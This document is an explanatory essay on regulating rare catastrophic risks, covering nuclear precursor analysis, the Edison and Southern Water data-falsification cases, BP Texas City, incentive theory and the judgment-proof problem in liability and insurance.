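The chance of core damage by this route is 0.04 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The NRC has used a frequency of core damage from all causes of 1 in 10,000 a year as a benchmark for whether a reactor is safe enough.

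The calculation assumes that the two generators fail independently. If there is also a 0.5% chance that something disables both at once, such as bad fuel or a maintenance crew making the same mistake on each, the probability of losing both triples from 0.25% to about 0.75%. Analysts include such common causes, but they have less data on them than on ordinary breakdowns, and they can't include a cause nobody has thought of.

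The first major study of this kind, which Norman Rasmussen directed for the government, appeared in 1975 and put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had by then run for well under 1,000 reactor-years in total, so Rasmussen's figure implied a less than 5% chance of such an accident by that date. One accident cannot prove that the figure was too low. The study did better at identifying how an accident might happen, since it had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which contributed to this one.

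### Learning from near misses

Since 1979, the NRC has also used these models to judge how close real events came to core damage. Its analysts take what went wrong as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, which is called the conditional core damage probability. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

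Suppose the simplified reactor loses its outside power. With both generators available, the conditional probability of core damage is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 4,000. If one generator is out for repair, it is 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200. The second event is twenty times more dangerous, even though in both cases a generator might start normally and keep the plant supplied with power.

A broken backup generator can count as a precursor even if there is no power cut. If the generator was broken for 30 days and the outside supply never failed, the analyst multiplies the chance of a power cut during those 30 days, about 0.33%, by the additional chance of core damage if one had occurred. The result is an added risk of core damage of about 16 in a million. This measures the danger of running a reactor with a broken backup, whereas the same 30 days would count as good performance if judged by capacity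 factor.

The most serious precursor of recent decades was at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in March 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick was left to hold in water at very high pressure. The NRC put the added probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000. The agency had wanted the plant to inspect for cracks by the end of 2001 but let it keep running until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. The pressure to keep producing therefore affected the safety regulator as well as the company.

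In principle, a regulator could charge companies for precursors. If a meltdown would cost $100 billion, the expected harm from the power cut with one generator missing is $500 million. A charge that large would give a company a strong reason not to leave a generator broken. But if the company could persuade the regulator that the remaining generator had a 2% chance of failing instead of 5%, the charge would fall to $200 million, so the company would have reason to dispute every assumption in the model. The NRC also finds most precursors in reports that plants must file. A large charge would give plants a reason to describe events less fully, which is the problem Zech raised about bonuses.

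### The Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC stopped using SALP in the late 1990s and introduced the Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. The new process combines indicators that plants report every quarter with inspectors' findings. Each result is green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern.

One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns, or scrams, per 7,000 hours of operation. A reactor with two scrams in 8,000 hours scores 1.75, which is green. A score above 3 is white, above 6 is yellow and above 25 is red. Other indicators cover areas such as backup system reliability, reactor coolant leaks, emergency drills and workers' radiation exposure.

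For many inspection findings, the colour depends on how much the problem increased the risk of core damage. An increase of less than 1 in a million a year is green, and each tenfold step above that moves the finding up one colour. If poor maintenance caused the 30-day generator failure in the example, the finding would be yellow. Regulators can therefore compare a broken generator with a faulty valve, but the comparison is only as accurate as the risk model.

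Worse results lead to more inspections and closer supervision, and in the worst cases the NRC can order a plant to shut down. There is no bonus for green results. A white result costs the owner money because it pays for the inspectors' time, but the sum is small compared with a day's lost output. The scram indicator has sharp thresholds like those the NRC criticised in 1991, but crossing one mainly brings more scrutiny. An operator who hesitated to scram the reactor because a fourth scram would turn the plant white would be putting safety at risk, so it helps that little money depends on the indicator.

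The indicators can also miss a serious problem entirely. Before workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, the plant's indicators were green.

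## When companies falsify or misdirect safety measures

Lando Zech warned in 1987 that nuclear workers who stood to lose a bonus would be less open about problems. In 1997, Southern California Edison began a performance-based plan that paid it for keeping employee injuries low. It collected $20 million in safety rewards before regulators learned that its records left out many injuries. The fullest account is the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008), which relies heavily on Edison's own investigations.

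### Edison's injury target

The plan measured injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. The commission set the target at 13.0, based on Edison's records for 1987–1993, with a dead band of 0.3 on either side. Edison had a little over 12,000 employees, so 0.3 was roughly 36 injuries a year. The commission later reset the target using the latest seven years of company data, to 9.8 in 2002 and 8.6 in 2003. Those data left out injuries, so Edison's underreporting made its later targets harder to meet honestly.

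The measure added first-aid cases to the more serious injuries that employers must record under workplace safety law. A broken leg counted the same as a bandaged finger. The larger count was meant to make the figures more stable, but small injuries are also the easiest to leave out. Edison reported these totals:

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-aid cases | 511 | 320 | 227 | 174 | 96 | 72 |
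| Recordable injuries | 702 | 684 | 586 | 457 | 413 | 299 |
| Total | 1,213 | 1,004 | 813 | 631 | 509 | 371 |

The total fell by 69% in five years. The drop should have looked suspicious, because minor injuries normally far outnumber serious ones, and Edison reported fewer minor injuries every year. The commission's investigators cited Heinrich's triangle, an old rule of thumb that there are 300 minor injuries for every 29 serious ones and one very serious one. At that ratio, the 299 recordable injuries in 2002 would have come with about 3,000 first-aid cases, but Edison reported 72. The Mohave site alone had another 185 that year that it never reported to the department that kept the company's count.

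### How injuries disappeared from the records

Some of the undercounting was due to carelessness. Edison never set up a system to collect all first-aid cases, and the manager who developed the measure testified that he had no clear definition of first aid. The company's auditors did not know that first-aid cases affected the reward until the investigation began. The 1987–1993 records were also incomplete, so the original target was wrong, and nobody could calculate what Edison would have earned with accurate figures.

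Carelessness is a weaker excuse for the undercounting of recordable injuries. An internal audit in 1999 found that Edison had left more than 100 of them out of its 1998 log. The company had reported an 8% fall for that year, when there had actually been a rise of at least 4%. A review at the San Onofre nuclear plant then found 30 misclassified injuries out of about 100, including 13 that the plant should have recorded as serious. The plant's safety group, with its managers' support, declined to correct most of the classifications that other departments had challenged.

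Some employees said they didn't report injuries because they thought aches and sprains were part of the job. Others feared that the company would discipline them for the unsafe act that caused the injury. Some supervisors encouraged injured workers to treat themselves, see their own doctor instead of the company's, or record days off as sick leave or holiday. A supervisor whose group had many recordable injuries could get a bad evaluation and lose pay.

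Edison's reward went to shareholders, but a bonus scheme called Results Sharing gave employees a similar incentive. By 1999, a typical unionised worker could earn up to about $3,600 a year from it, compared with $400 originally. In the division that ran the power lines, safety and customer satisfaction together made up 30% of the bonus goals in 1999 and 40% in 2000. Some safety bonuses depended on a whole group's record, so a worker who reported a sprained wrist could cost colleagues money. Some grew with each period without an injury, so breaking a long streak was especially expensive.

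Edison concluded that the bonuses had contributed significantly to the under-reporting of less severe injuries. The bonus program, Results Sharing, began in 1995, two years before the performance-based plan, so Edison might have under-reported injuries even if the commission had never offered it a reward. The program also counted only recordable injuries, so it doesn't directly explain the missing first-aid cases. But the commission's reward did give managers a reason not to look too closely at injury figures that kept improving.

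### The anonymous letters

The plan also paid Edison for satisfied customers. An outside company, Maritz Research, telephoned customers and asked them to rate Edison's service from 1 to 5+. The original target was for 64% of answers to be 5 or 5+. Results within three percentage points of the target brought no reward or penalty, and each point beyond that gained or cost the company $2 million, up to $10 million a year.

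In March 2003, an Edison executive received an anonymous letter alleging that planners, the employees who design customers' electrical connections, were giving Maritz wrong telephone numbers to manipulate the results. Edison's auditors investigated and concluded that any problems were inadvertent. A second letter, in November, alleged that managers had encouraged the practice and that senior executives knew. This time Edison hired outside lawyers. The investigators found that planners had left numbers blank, scrambled digits, or entered their own numbers or those of relatives. Planners had also given customers pens and golf balls with "5+" slogans, and some had told customers that any score below 5 was a failure.

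Edison informed the commission in March 2004 and decided to also check its injury and reliability figures. A preliminary review found that first-aid cases were missing, and a full investigation of the injury records began that July. None of the letters the commission describes mentioned injuries, so Edison discovered the safety problem only because it widened an inquiry into telephone surveys.

### Edison's defence

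Edison admitted that its safety data were unreliable and offered to give up all the safety rewards. But it argued that the first-aid measure could never have worked, because every employee who put a plaster on a small cut would have had to report it. The commission replied that Edison had accepted the measure, that state regulations defined first aid, and that the company had kept asking for the rewards.

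The two sides disagreed more about the surveys. Edison denied that senior managers knew about the false numbers and said the falsification had not changed the results. Maritz completed interviews for only about 1.6% of the records it received, so Edison calculated that a planner would have to alter 62 records, on average, to affect one interview.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a small sample still reflects the list it comes from. Suppose 70% of planners' customers would give a 5 or 5+, and planners make a fifth of the rest unreachable. The list would then have 24 unhappy customers for every 70 happy ones, so the score would rise to about 74.5%, whether Maritz calls 1% of the list or all of it. Planning was one of four areas in the average, so the overall score would rise by about 1.1 points, worth $2.2 million outside the dead band.

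Edison had better evidence in its scores, which did not fall appreciably after it stopped these practices in 2004. A statistician it hired also found no sign that the planners who had falsified numbers had materially changed the results. The commission rejected his analysis, pointing out that satisfaction had risen 20–30% above earlier levels in 1997–2000, although about half the experienced planners had retired and the workload had grown. When Edison showed that some overworked offices had low scores, the commission inferred that even more manipulation must have occurred elsewhere. By that reasoning, neither high nor low scores could have helped Edison. The commission argued more convincingly that a company should not keep rewards based on data its own staff had corrupted, whatever the exact effect.

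### What Edison paid

| Sanction | Amount |
|---|---|
| Safety rewards refunded | $20 million |
| Safety rewards forgone | $15 million |
| Customer-satisfaction rewards refunded | $28 million |
| Customer-satisfaction rewards forgone | $20 million |
| Bonus funding refunded to customers | $32.7 million |
| Fine | $30 million |

The commission put the total at $146 million in its press release, *CPUC Penalizes Edison $146 Million for Falsifying Data* (2008). But $83 million of that was rewards Edison had to give up, which only put it back where it would have been without them. Its additional loss was $62.7 million, made up of the fine and the bonus funding. A company that expected to gain $83 million by falsifying its data and to lose $62.7 million if caught would come out ahead on average unless its chance of getting caught was above 57%. Legal costs and reputational damage would lower that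 threshold, but it is still high for a fraud that lasted seven years.

Investigators wanted a fine of up to $102 million, and the presiding judge recommended $40 million. The California Public Utilities Commission chose $30 million because Edison had cooperated so well after the letters arrived, and because the commission did not want to discourage other companies from reporting themselves.

The dispute over the reliability figures ended in a settlement, which the commission approved in its *Decision Adopting the Performance-Based Ratemaking Phase 2 Settlement Agreement* (2009). Edison maintained that the figures were reliable. It gave customers a $4 million credit and dropped its claim to another $2 million, but kept $8 million in earlier rewards. There was no hearing, so the settlement doesn't establish whether the figures were accurate. Edison also agreed not to propose any new financial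 incentive for employee safety or customer satisfaction until the end of its 2015 rate-case cycle.

### Southern Water's missing samples

Southern Water, which treats sewage in the south of England, hid poor results by preventing samples of its treated water from being taken. These samples show whether its treatment works meet limits on what they release into rivers and the sea. Ofwat (2019), the economic regulator for water companies in England and Wales, found that senior managers were among the employees who deliberately prevented the sampling. The company then reported false compliance figures.

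Many of Southern's works had long-standing problems because the company had not maintained them properly or invested in time. Edison's planners were short of experienced staff when they began altering telephone numbers. In both cases, meeting the target honestly would have been slow and expensive, while changing the data cost almost nothing.

Southern had to restate its performance for 2010–2017. With correct figures, it would have paid penalties under Ofwat's price controls, worth £91.2 million by 2019 including an adjustment for the delay. Ofwat made the company return this sum to customers. It also decided that a fine of £37.7 million was appropriate, but reduced it to £3 million because Southern agreed to give customers a further £31.7 million and to repay them sooner than usual.

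The law limits such a fine to 10% of turnover, or about £56 million in this case, which is much less than the penalties the company had avoided by misreporting. Southern also faced prosecution for the pollution itself. The Environment Agency's *Ofwat announces £126 million penalty for Southern Water* mentions a separate criminal investigation that began in 2016, and in 2021 a court fined the company £90 million for illegal sewage discharges.

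Ofwat (2026) confirmed that Southern had completed its commitments, including more than 1,000 actions at its treatment works and a yearly review of whether executives' incentives encourage bad behaviour. It also said the company still had to do more to meet its wider legal duties.

### Accurate figures that measured the wrong risk

Better records could have corrected Edison's injury count but would not have helped BP at its Texas City refinery. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP set up a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

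The Baker Panel reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of process safety, meaning control of the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. This finding would hold even if every injury record was accurate. Most workplace injuries are falls, strains and cuts. A company can prevent many of them with handrails, gloves and careful driving, but these won't fix a faulty level gauge on a distillation tower. A bonus based on the injury rate would also give managers a reason to buy handrails before fixing the gauge, an example of the wider problem of neglected tasks.

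Texas City also shows that a regulator can infer only so much from Heinrich's triangle. The California commission accepted that records of minor injuries help to prevent serious ones, which is plausible when both have the same cause. For example, if line workers often get small electric shocks, one of them may eventually get a fatal one. But a drop in cut fingers at San Onofre would have been almost no evidence about the risk of a reactor accident, even if Edison had recorded every injury.

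A regulator can detect a false count by comparing it with something the company doesn't control, such as hospital records, but this check won't catch an accurate count of the wrong thing. The regulator has to count events that can lead to the accident it fears, as the NRC does with precursors. The Baker Panel recommended that BP develop indicators specifically for process safety. The oil industry later adopted standard measures that include leaks of dangerous materials and the number of times a safety system has to act. These events are much more closely related to explosions than sprained ankles are, although a company paid for low numbers could under-report them too.

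### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Independent data collection works only if the company doesn't control what reaches the collector. Maritz was independent, but it called phone numbers that Edison supplied. Edison's meter readers also decided which customers Maritz could survey, by pressing a button after a memorable conversation. Edison conceded that nobody could check whether they pressed it after bad conversations. Southern's case involved samples that nobody took, so even an honest laboratory could not have tested them.

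Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment tested these changes together, so it is stronger evidence for the whole package than for any one change. It also involved pollution that a second auditor could measure again, which isn't possible with an unreported injury from months earlier.

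Edison audited its injury records in 1998, 1999 and 2001, and kept claiming rewards even after the 1999 audit found serious errors. The audits might have achieved more if the results had gone straight to the commission, which could have stopped the payments. The commission could also have noticed that first-aid cases were implausibly rare, but it reviewed the plan in 1999 and left the safety measure unchanged. Ofwat now requires independent assurance of Southern's reports on its corrective work.

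Whistleblowers did more than the auditors to expose the Edison fraud, but the manipulation had gone on for about six years before the first letter arrived, and that letter alone was not enough. In focus groups, 62% of Edison employees said fear of retaliation would stop them from reporting unethical behaviour. This suggests that protection matters, though it doesn't show how many more people would have spoken up with better protection. There is also some evidence for paying whistleblowers. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds they studied in American healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so the payments may not explain the whole gap. The California Public Utilities Commission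 paid no one in the Edison case, but said it might consider such payments in future schemes.

Penalties for missing or false data make sense, but neither case tests how well they deter companies. The investigators in the Edison case wanted the commission to presume that the missing data would have shown poor performance and to impose the maximum performance penalties, including $35 million for safety. The commission refused because it thought this too speculative. A regulator could avoid this problem by announcing in advance that it will treat any year without reliable records as if the company had performed at the worst level. A company would then lose money by keeping poor records instead of gaining from them. The rule would need an exception for companies that promptly correct their own mistakes, since they would otherwise have a strong reason to hide them.

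The main evidence for removing rewards for low injury counts comes from Edison's interviews. Many employees and supervisors gave the bonuses as a reason for not reporting minor injuries, although some said the sums were too small to matter. Nobody compared reporting before and after a change in the bonuses, so the size of the effect is unknown. Removing the rewards would also leave much of the pressure to underreport if supervisors could still lose pay over a high count. Southern's new bonus rule is narrower. Staff cannot earn a bonus for personal goals on wastewater compliance if the company misses its own targets, but they still have a reason to make the company's results look good.

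A regulator that still wants to pay for fewer injuries could count only those that are hard to hide, such as deaths and injuries that put someone in hospital. Even a company as large as Edison would have few of these in a year, so its payment would depend much more on luck.

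## Why weak measures and rare failures limit incentives

Edison needed better records and BP needed better indicators, but accurate figures would solve only part of the problem. People who earn more for one task give less attention to the others, and it is hard to estimate the likelihood of a rare accident even from perfect records.

### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. It begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. The paper's model shows the conditions under which paying for test scores leads to this neglect.

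A utility's managers face a similar choice if the regulator can measure output but not safety. Call their output effort a and their safety effort s. The regulator pays b for each unit of a and nothing for s, and the effort costs the managers

Cost = ½a² + ½(s − 1)² + ½as

The first term makes each additional unit of output effort harder than the last. The second is zero when s is 1, so the managers would do one unit of safety work without extra pay, perhaps out of professional pride. The third makes each task more burdensome as the managers do more of the other.

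The managers increase output effort until another unit would cost them as much as it earns. They increase safety effort until another unit would start to cost them something, because it earns nothing:

b = a + ½s

0 = (s − 1) + ½a

Solving these gives a = (4b − 2)/3 and s = (4 − 2b)/3:

| Pay per unit of output effort (b) | Output effort (a) | Safety effort (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
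| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Tripling the pay cuts safety effort by two-thirds because the managers are busier with other work. They haven't falsified anything, and they care about safety as much as before.

The regulator may still want to pay for output. Each extra unit of output effort displaces half a unit of safety effort, so the best rate in this example is the value of a unit of output effort minus half the value of a unit of safety effort. If a unit of output effort is worth 1.5 and a unit of safety effort is worth 1, the regulator should pay 1. If a unit of safety effort is instead worth 2, the formula gives a rate of 0.5, but managers make no output effort at that rate, so a fixed salary would do just as well.

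Luck weakens the best incentive further. If chance affects measured output and the managers dislike risk, they will want compensation for an uncertain income. The formula in Holmstrom and Milgrom then becomes, for this example,

b = (value of output effort − ½ × value of safety effort) ÷ (1 + ¾rσ²)

where σ² is the variance of the random error and r measures how much the managers dislike risk. If r × σ² is 1, the best rate falls from 1 to about 0.57.

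The model assumes that pay rises in a straight line with measured output, that random errors are normally distributed, and that the employer knows what each task is worth and how the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom think it suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in work where profits build up from steady effort. Power cuts fit this description fairly well, but catastrophes don't, because years of neglect may have no measurable result until one enormous loss. The model also relies on people doing some unmeasured work for a fixed salary. If managers would do safety work only if paid for it, removing the output bonus would not produce any.

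The conclusion reverses if work on one task makes the other easier. If the last term of the cost is −½as instead of +½as, safety effort rises from 1.67 to 2 to 2.33 as b rises from 0.5 to 1 to 1.5. Repairing a faulty pump at a reactor improves both output and safety, which fits Hausman's results, but testing an emergency generator takes up the same crews' time and adds nothing to output in a normal year. A production incentive can therefore encourage some safety tasks at a plant and crowd out others.

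Holmstrom and Milgrom also found an extreme case in which the employer should pay no bonus. A homeowner can easily measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, and each hour spent on one task takes an hour from the other, any bonus for speed would lead the builder to spend every hour on speed. The homeowner should therefore pay a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. In the utility example, effort shifts gradually as the bonus rises, so a modest bonus can be worth its side effects.

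Some evidence from ordinary businesses fits the theory. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own salespeople instead of using independent agents. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of each additional dollar of sales, while managers of chain-owned restaurants usually had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that franchisees also own the restaurant's future value, so they have a reason not to run it down to raise this year's sales. PG&E's 28-year settlement at Diablo Canyon gave it a similar reason to look after the plant. These comparisons are only suggestive, because companies choose their own arrangements, possibly for other reasons.

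An employer can also protect an unmeasured task without changing the pay for the measured one. It can give the two tasks to different people, with strong incentives for the person whose work it can measure and a fixed salary for the other. Or it can forbid some activities that compete for a worker's time. For example, a utility could put its safety inspectors on fixed pay and give them a budget that production managers cannot cut. That would stop the managers from cutting inspections to raise their own bonuses, but the board could still cut the inspection budget to raise profits.

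### Cost savings against accident prevention

A price cap strongly rewards a company for one measured task, cutting costs. Regulators usually add payments for quality, but they cannot do so if nobody can verify the quality.

*Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) considers what a regulator can do in that case. If customers can judge quality before they buy, the regulator can reward sales, since better quality attracts more customers. If they discover it only afterwards, current sales don't reflect quality. Laffont and Tirole found that the regulator's only remaining tool is then the rule for how much of the company's costs to reimburse. Ofgem's sharing rates involve the same trade-off, since a company with a smaller share has less reason to skimp on quality but also less reason to avoid waste. Protection against catastrophe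 is even harder for customers to judge, because they can use a service for decades without discovering how close it came to disaster.

*Regulation, Moral Hazard and Insurance of Environmental Risks* (Laffont, 1995) applies this kind of reasoning to a monopoly that could cause an environmental disaster, and concludes that strong incentives to cut costs may conflict with safety. In Laffont's model, as described in *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly* (Hiriart and Thomas, 2015), the regulator sees the company's total costs but not how hard it works to reduce them or how much care it takes to prevent accidents. Both kinds of effort draw on the same limited capacity. The regulator can penalise the company after an accident, but cannot take more than the company has.

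A penalty makes care worthwhile for the company only if it is large enough:

Smallest effective penalty = extra cost of care ÷ reduction in the probability of an accident

Suppose care costs an extra $10 million a year and reduces the annual probability of an accident to 0.1%:

| Probability without care | Smallest effective penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million |
| 1% | $1.1 billion |
| 0.2% | $10 billion |

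In the last row, neglect doubles the risk, but a $9 billion penalty would still be too small to deter it. Neglect would save the company $10 million for certain and add only $9 million to its expected penalties.

If the company doesn't have $1.1 billion to lose, the regulator has to let it earn that much in profits, which it would forfeit after an accident. Customers or taxpayers would then pay $1.1 billion to get $10 million worth of care. Cutting costs makes it more burdensome to take care, so strong incentives to cut costs would require a larger penalty and therefore larger profits. Safety can be obtained for less money if those incentives are weaker.

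Laffont worked out the best contract for two extreme cases, assuming that the potential harm is large enough to justify care in both. When neglect makes an accident almost certain, the regulator can use ordinary cost incentives, because a small penalty is enough to ensure care. When neglect hardly changes the probability of an accident, the regulator should not induce any cost-cutting effort.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose, as a rough example, that strong incentives save customers $20 million a year but distract managers from preventing a $50 billion accident. If the distraction raises the annual probability of the accident by 0.05 percentage points, it adds $25 million in expected harm, and weaker incentives are better. If the increase is only 0.03 points, the added expected harm is $15 million, and customers are better off with the strong incentives. A regulator that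 chooses weaker incentives would find this hard to defend at a price review, because it gives up $20 million every year to reduce the chance of an accident that probably wouldn't have happened that year anyway.

Hiriart and Thomas dispute that cost-cutting and care are incompatible goals. In their model, the two compete less directly than in Laffont's, and companies' efficiency varies more finely. They find that a regulator can always induce both kinds of effort, provided it leaves the company enough profit. In some cases the regulator should demand more cost-cutting than would otherwise be ideal, because this reduces the profit it has to leave the company.

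Their formulas are less encouraging for rare accidents, however. If care reduces the annual probability from 1% to 0.1%, the regulator should ask for less cost-cutting than would otherwise be ideal if care makes further cost-cutting even 1% more burdensome. Hiriart and Thomas also accept that the regulator would give up on cost-cutting if the necessary profits cost too much, as in Laffont's extreme case. The two papers therefore disagree less than they first appear to about the accidents that matter most here.

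Few American regulators seem to have used this theory. Joskow reviewed perhaps 100 reports, orders and similar documents and concluded that it had left "very few clearly visible footprints" on the design of American schemes. The documents rarely if ever mentioned ideas such as moral hazard, the economists' term for the problem of effort nobody can observe. Regulators may have had good reason to be cautious, because the models assume that someone knows by how much neglect raises the probability of an accident.

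### What accident-free years reveal

Imagine two companies, one with an average of one catastrophic accident per 100 years and the other with one per 1,000 years. If accidents occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is

P(no accidents) = e^(−rate × years)

The probability of no failures over ten years is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, for the dangerous company and e^(−0.01), or about 0.99, for the safe one, so both will probably have a perfect record. If a regulator initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind, ten clean years should raise its confidence that the company is the safe one from 50% to only 52%.

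A bonus for clean years would therefore go to both companies nearly every year. At $1 million per clean year, the dangerous company could expect about $990,000 a year and the safe one about $999,000. The reward for being ten times safer would be about $9,000 a year, which is less than the cost of employing one inspector.

Common failures are much more informative than rare ones. If a network averages 1,000 independent faults a year, the annual count would typically vary by about 32 through chance alone. If its equipment deteriorated and the true rate rose by 10%, the additional 100 faults would stand out within a year. For a network that averages ten serious gas escapes a year, a 10% rise would take about 100 years to stand out as clearly.

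To be 95% confident that a company's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 per year, a regulator needs a record of about 3,000 years without a failure. A company with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of achieving a record that long. Thirty companies could accumulate 3,000 company-years in a century. For the NRC's benchmark of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors would need about 300 years without an accident.

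Even this assumes that all the companies have the same, unchanging rate. Suppose 99 companies have a rate of 1 in 10,000 and one has a rate of 1 in 100. The group would still have about a 55% chance of getting through 30 years, or 3,000 company-years, without an accident, although one company's rate is ten times the limit. Old records also become less useful when technology changes. A pipeline may stay in the ground for fifty years, but an AI developer may replace its main model within months, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

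An accident is stronger evidence than a clean record. If the regulator began with even odds that a company was dangerous, at least one accident in ten years should make it about 91% sure that the company is dangerous. But if only one company in 100 is dangerous, an accident raises the probability to just 9%, so most companies that had accidents would be safe ones with bad luck. Economists might still want to penalise companies that have accidents, because the threat of a penalty can encourage care even if careful companies are sometimes penalised. However, the threat works only if the company could pay the penalty.

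### When the harm is larger than the company

Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they cause is "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a person treats any liability larger than their assets as if it equaled their assets. Someone with $30,000 in assets has the same reason to avoid causing $100,000 of harm as $30,000 of harm.

The same is true of a company with $100 billion in assets that could cause $1 trillion of harm. If the annual probability of that harm is 0.1%, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected penalty is at most $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm.

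To see how this affects spending, suppose the probability is 0.1% when the company spends $100 million a year on safety, and halves each time it doubles that spending. Suppose also that the company must pay for any accident it causes, up to the value of its assets:

| Safety spending per year | Probability of accident | Spending + expected harm | Spending + company's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
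| $50m | 0.2% | $2,050m | $250m |
| $100m | 0.1% | $1,100m | $200m |
| $200m | 0.05% | $700m | $250m |
| $316m | 0.032% | $632m | $348m |

The company's total cost is lowest when it spends $100 million on safety, while society's is lowest when the company spends about $316 million. At the level the company chooses, spending another $1 million would reduce expected harm by about $10 million but save the company only about $1 million.

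Limited assets also encourage companies to take on projects they shouldn't take on at all. If the project brings in $300 million a year before safety and accident costs, the company earns $100 million after them and goes ahead. But even with the best level of safety spending, the project costs society at least $632 million a year. Shavell's example was a utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm.

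The law can reduce the shortfall in care by making companies pay only if they were negligent. A company that spends the required $316 million then owes nothing after an accident. Under the ordinary rule, it pays regardless of fault, so spending more only makes a payment less likely. With assets of $250 billion, a quarter of the potential harm, the company in the example would find it just worth meeting the negligence standard, whereas under the ordinary rule it would spend only about $158 million. With assets of $100 billion, it would still choose to be negligent, because that would cost it $200 million a year in total, compared with $316 million for complying.

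This assumes that a court can tell how much care was enough. Shavell also assumed, for simplicity, that taking care requires effort but not money. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, MacMinn (2002) argued that the comparison between the two legal rules depends on this second assumption. Most safety measures at a utility cost money.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make the company pay for the whole risk in advance. If it had to buy $1 trillion of cover at a fair price, the premium would equal the expected harm. The premium would be $1 billion if the company spent $100 million on safety, but only $316 million if it spent $316 million. The company would choose to spend the larger amount, and it would abandon the project if the revenue didn't cover both the safety spending and the premium.

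The company won't buy this insurance voluntarily, because $900 million of the $1 billion premium would cover harm it would never have to pay for if uninsured. Shavell found that some people with limited assets may still buy insurance because they dislike risk, but those with too few assets will buy none.

The result also depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the company is. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium whatever the company does, so a fully insured company has no financial reason to take care. Shavell gives the example of a utility with $200 million in assets that has to buy $1 billion of insurance for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the operators have been trained, the utility may spend less on training than it would if its own $200 million were at risk. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because of this concern.

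An insurer can easily check whether a plant has a particular valve, but it is harder to judge whether operators would respond well in an emergency. The insurer also has no more accident data than the regulator, so it can't set an accurate premium from a short accident-free record. Insurers have limited assets too, and a $1 trillion policy is useful only if the insurer could pay that much. Simply transferring a company's judgment-proof problem to someone else doesn't make the company safer.

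A regulator could instead require a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that such requirements may exclude some companies that ought to operate. For example, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of harm but have an expected harm of only $100,000. A company that could afford the $100,000 might not have the millions. In the trillion-dollar example, a requirement to hold assets equal to the harm would exclude almost every company.

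Courts can also hold a company's parent or shareholders liable. This helps if they have their own money at stake and some control over the company's decisions. The threat of prison can influence an executive who would lose little if the company went bankrupt, but Shavell notes that criminal punishment is costly for society.

### Charging for precursors

Charging for near misses splits the penalty into amounts a company may be able to afford. Suppose one precursor in 100 leads to the $1 trillion accident, and the company has one precursor every ten years. The charge for each precursor would be its expected harm of $10 billion, which a company with $100 billion can pay. The company's expected charge is $1 billion a year, the same as the expected harm, so the judgment-proof problem disappears.

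Precursors also provide evidence sooner. If one precursor in 100 leads to an accident, 30 company-years without a precursor would give the regulator the same confidence as 3,000 without an accident. But the comparison depends on the one-in-100 figure being correct. If one in ten leads to an accident, those 30 years would show only that the accident rate is below about 1 in 100 per company-year. A regulator that charged for precursors would have to trust its risk model enough to take billions of dollars from a company.

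Reporting is the other difficulty, because companies usually discover precursors themselves. If a company that conceals a precursor has a 20% chance of getting caught, the total penalty on discovery has to exceed $50 billion to make an honest report cheaper than concealment. If the chance is 5%, the penalty has to exceed $200 billion, which is more than the company owns. The judgment-proof problem therefore also limits the punishment for hiding precursors.

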